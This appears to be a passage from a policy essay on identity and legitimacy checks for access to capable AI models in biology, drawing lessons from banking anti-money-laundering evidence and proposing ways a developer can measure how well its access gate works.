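| Main proof of legitimacy | An institution's endorsement | Affiliation, then identity and scientific work, then a specific project | Identity, then a biosafety certificate |
| Researchers without an institution | Need an institution to sponsor them | Can show membership of a relevant group or give a reasonable explanation | Can seek manual approval if they can't get a certificate |
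| Monitoring | Screening of designs and of behavior over time | Oversight of tools on the developer's servers | Classification of each answer, with extra logging in doubtful cases |

The proposals disagree most about people outside established institutions. Feldman and colleagues see little reason for someone with no affiliation to have independent access to tools that could design a pandemic pathogen. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy often favor rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They want reviewers to be flexible about what evidence they accept, but a reasonable explanation is easier to fake than a university's endorsement.

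Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of all queries. Most users would never notice the check, but a virologist might run into it many times a day until they obtained the right certificate.

None of the three papers tests its scheme on real applicants, so the case for these schemes depends largely on how well similar systems have worked elsewhere. Carter and Butchello borrow from DNA synthesis companies, which check customers before shipping orders. Feldman and colleagues borrow from banking, which they call a "proven model."

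### How much criminal money banks' checks stop

Since 1970 the US Bank Secrecy Act and later laws have required banks to identify their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. Banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000. Judge and Kashyap (2024) point out in *Anti-Money Laundering* that this threshold has never changed, so inflation has greatly widened its reach, much as it did with the accredited-investor thresholds.

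Authorities recover very little criminal money under these rules. Judge and Kashyap cite a United Nations estimate of 0.2 percent worldwide. Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) estimates that EU countries froze 2.2 percent of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and confiscated 1.1 percent. The EU's confiscation rate was still below 2 percent in January 2026, according to a working paper described in Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%*.

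The rules are also expensive. LexisNexis, which sells compliance tools, estimated from a survey that financial crime compliance cost $274 billion worldwide in 2022. Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) concludes that compliance costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover. In the figures behind this, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities recover about $3 billion of $3 trillion in criminal funds, and compliance costs over $300 billion.

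These recovery rates are much less certain than they look, because nobody knows how much criminal money exists. Europol itself warns that many estimates are "mythical numbers" with unclear methods. Criminals also spend some of their money on further crimes without putting it through a bank, so banks have no chance to stop it.

Europol's estimate of the amount frozen is also weak because Europol left out the highest and lowest national figures for each year when calculating an average. The highest was between €4.4 billion and €9.1 billion, while Europol estimated €2.4 billion for the whole EU. Including the highest figure would make the share of money frozen several times larger, although courts may later return some of those assets.

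*How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025) found no evidence that laundering had declined or become harder or more expensive. This makes it less likely that the recovery rate is low because the rules scare criminals away from banks and leave authorities little to seize. The rules may still deter some laundering, since researchers can't measure it well enough to rule out a modest effect.

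The strongest evidence for the rules comes from criminal investigations. Judge and Kashyap describe a GAO survey of more than 5,000 staff at six US law enforcement agencies, in which 72 percent said they had used banks' reports in existing cases. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) found a related bank report on the main suspect in over 83 percent of the cases they recommended for prosecution. Some of those reports may have added nothing, but Nazzari and Reuter also conclude that the system helps the police.

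Banking gives AI developers stronger evidence that identity checks and records help investigators after a crime than that they prevent one. Such help is useful against hacking, since catching an intruder can stop the next attack, but it is much less reassuring for biology, where the first attack could be a catastrophe.

### Why more reports did not clearly help

US banks and other financial businesses filed just over 60,000 suspicious activity reports in 1996 and 3.6 million in 2022. *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) examines the effect of such growth using data from 28 EU countries, where reports per person more than tripled on average between 2006 and 2014.

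Countries with more reports had more convictions, though each additional report seemed to add less. But the relationship disappeared when the analysis accounted for lasting differences between countries and for changes over time that affected all of them. More reports may still help in some countries, but the data don't show that a country can expect more convictions if it collects more reports.

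One explanation is that banks report too much. In a model by the economist Előd Takáts, which Jensen and colleagues discuss, if regulators fine banks for missing a suspicious transaction, banks report harmless ones to protect themselves. Investigators then struggle to find the important reports. Banks also can't easily learn which reports were useful. According to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), law enforcement agencies usually don't keep track, so the Treasury bureau that collects the reports can't tell the banks.

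A bank can also follow the required procedures on paper while missing serious crime. TD Bank's program had looked adequate, but the bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 after failing to monitor $18.3 trillion in transactions over about a decade (The Regulatory Review, *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?*, 2026). In April 2026 the Treasury proposed judging banks' programs more by their results and less by their procedures.

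False alarms can do lasting damage to customers. Maryland Today's *Banks’ Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* describes Alida, a retiree whose bank closed her account after someone deposited a suspicious $10,000 check in her name. She was a victim of identity theft, but no other bank in Maryland would accept her, and it took 16 months and a lawyer to clear her name.

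Under the shared lists in *Know Your Scientist*, one host's mistake could cut off a biologist's access everywhere, and Feldman and colleagues leave it to each host to design an appeals process. Hosts that share such lists should at least share the evidence behind them and remove a name everywhere when an appeal succeeds.

AI developers have two advantages over banks. A bank sees that a customer sent $9,000 abroad but not what the money was for, while a developer can read the request and the model's answer. A developer also reviews its own flags, so it can record which turned out to be misuse and adjust its monitor.

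### Tests a developer can run on its own gate

A developer that counts only suspended accounts or flagged requests would repeat the banks' mistake, because neither number measures the misuse that went undetected. It would learn more from test applications. Volunteers would apply under their real names, some describing their work honestly and others giving an invented employer or a false purpose. Managers would approve the test in advance, but the reviewers wouldn't know which applications were part of it.

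Suppose the reviewers admit 80 percent of the honest volunteers and 20 percent of the dishonest ones. If they admit real applicants at the same rates, the odds that an admitted user is malicious are a quarter of the odds for an applicant. The developer can calculate this reduction without knowing how many real applicants are malicious.

Volunteers probably won't try as hard as real attackers, so the developer should make the test easier for them. For tests of safeguards in general, Shah and colleagues suggest giving testers full knowledge of the defenses and choosing people who didn't build them. A volunteer who knows what reviewers look for is a better stand-in for an attacker who has spent months studying the program.

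Some volunteers should then use their access in ways that contradict their declared purpose, so the developer can time each stage of cutting them off separately. If the monitor flags an account after one day, the case waits five days for a reviewer, and the suspension takes another day, a faster monitor could save at most one day, while hiring more reviewers could save up to five.

Approval and appeal rates are easier to collect, and they can point to problems. A sudden rise in approvals may mean that attackers have learned what to write. If so, new test applications should also succeed more often. If individuals win far more appeals than companies, reviewers may be too suspicious of individuals.

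The developer should also publish the number of users and the number of confirmed cases of misuse in each tier, even when the number of cases is zero. Readers can't calculate a rate of misuse from a threat report that describes a few striking cases. Even with both numbers, tiers are hard to compare if the developer monitors one more closely than another, because closer monitoring finds more misuse.

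### How long it takes to detect a halving

To test whether a new check halves misuse, a developer could introduce it for a randomly chosen half of its users and compare the two groups. Wybitul suggests a similar partial rollout to measure how much legitimate use such checks discourage.

Say that 1 user in 1,000 commits detectable misuse each year without the new check, and 1 in 2,000 with it. The developer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, and no more than a 5 percent chance of seeing a difference when there is none. A standard approximation gives the number of user-years it needs in each group, where one user-year is one person using the model for a year:

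> user-years per group = 7.85 × (old rate + new rate) ÷ (old rate − new rate)²

The constant 7.85 comes from the 80 and 5 percent targets. With rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, each group needs about 47,000 user-years. Over that time, the developer would expect about 47 cases of misuse without the check and 24 with it. A program with 10,000 users has 5,000 in each group, so the comparison would take more than nine years.

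| Yearly misuse without the new check | Time needed with 10,000 users | Time needed with 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 users | 11 months | About 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000 users | 113 months | 11 months |
| 1 in 10,000 users | 94 years | 113 months |

The developer would need twice as long if it detected only half the misuse. It would also have trouble keeping everything else the same for nine years, since it will replace its models many times.

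Test applications give an answer much sooner because the developer controls how many are dishonest. The developer would need only about 80 dishonest volunteers under each version of the check to detect a fall in the share admitted from 40 percent to 20 percent. This measures who gets in rather than how much harm they do, but for a small program it may be the only result available in time to act on.

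Even if 1,000 users go three years without an incident, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one incident per 1,000 users a year.

### Comparing applicants near the bar

A developer can estimate what access adds by comparing applicants who barely pass with those who barely fail, as with investors just above and below the $1 million threshold. Suppose the developer scores applications out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. Over the following year, people who scored 70 to 72 report an average of three serious software flaws each, and those who scored 67 to 69 report two. Access then probably helps each person report about one more flaw, a benefit that applicants just below the cutoff miss.

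The developer can't compare misuse in the same way, because people it refused can't misuse the model. It can instead compare users who barely passed with users who scored above 90. If both groups misuse the model equally often, the score may not measure risk, though the developer would need many incidents to be sure. It could then lower the passing score for a few hundred randomly chosen applicants, starting with the tier where misuse would do the least harm.

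These comparisons work only if reviewers score applicants honestly. If the passing score is 70, a reviewer who likes an applicant with 69 points may find a reason to add one more. If far more applicants score exactly 70 than 69, the developer should have a sample regraded by someone who doesn't know the passing score.
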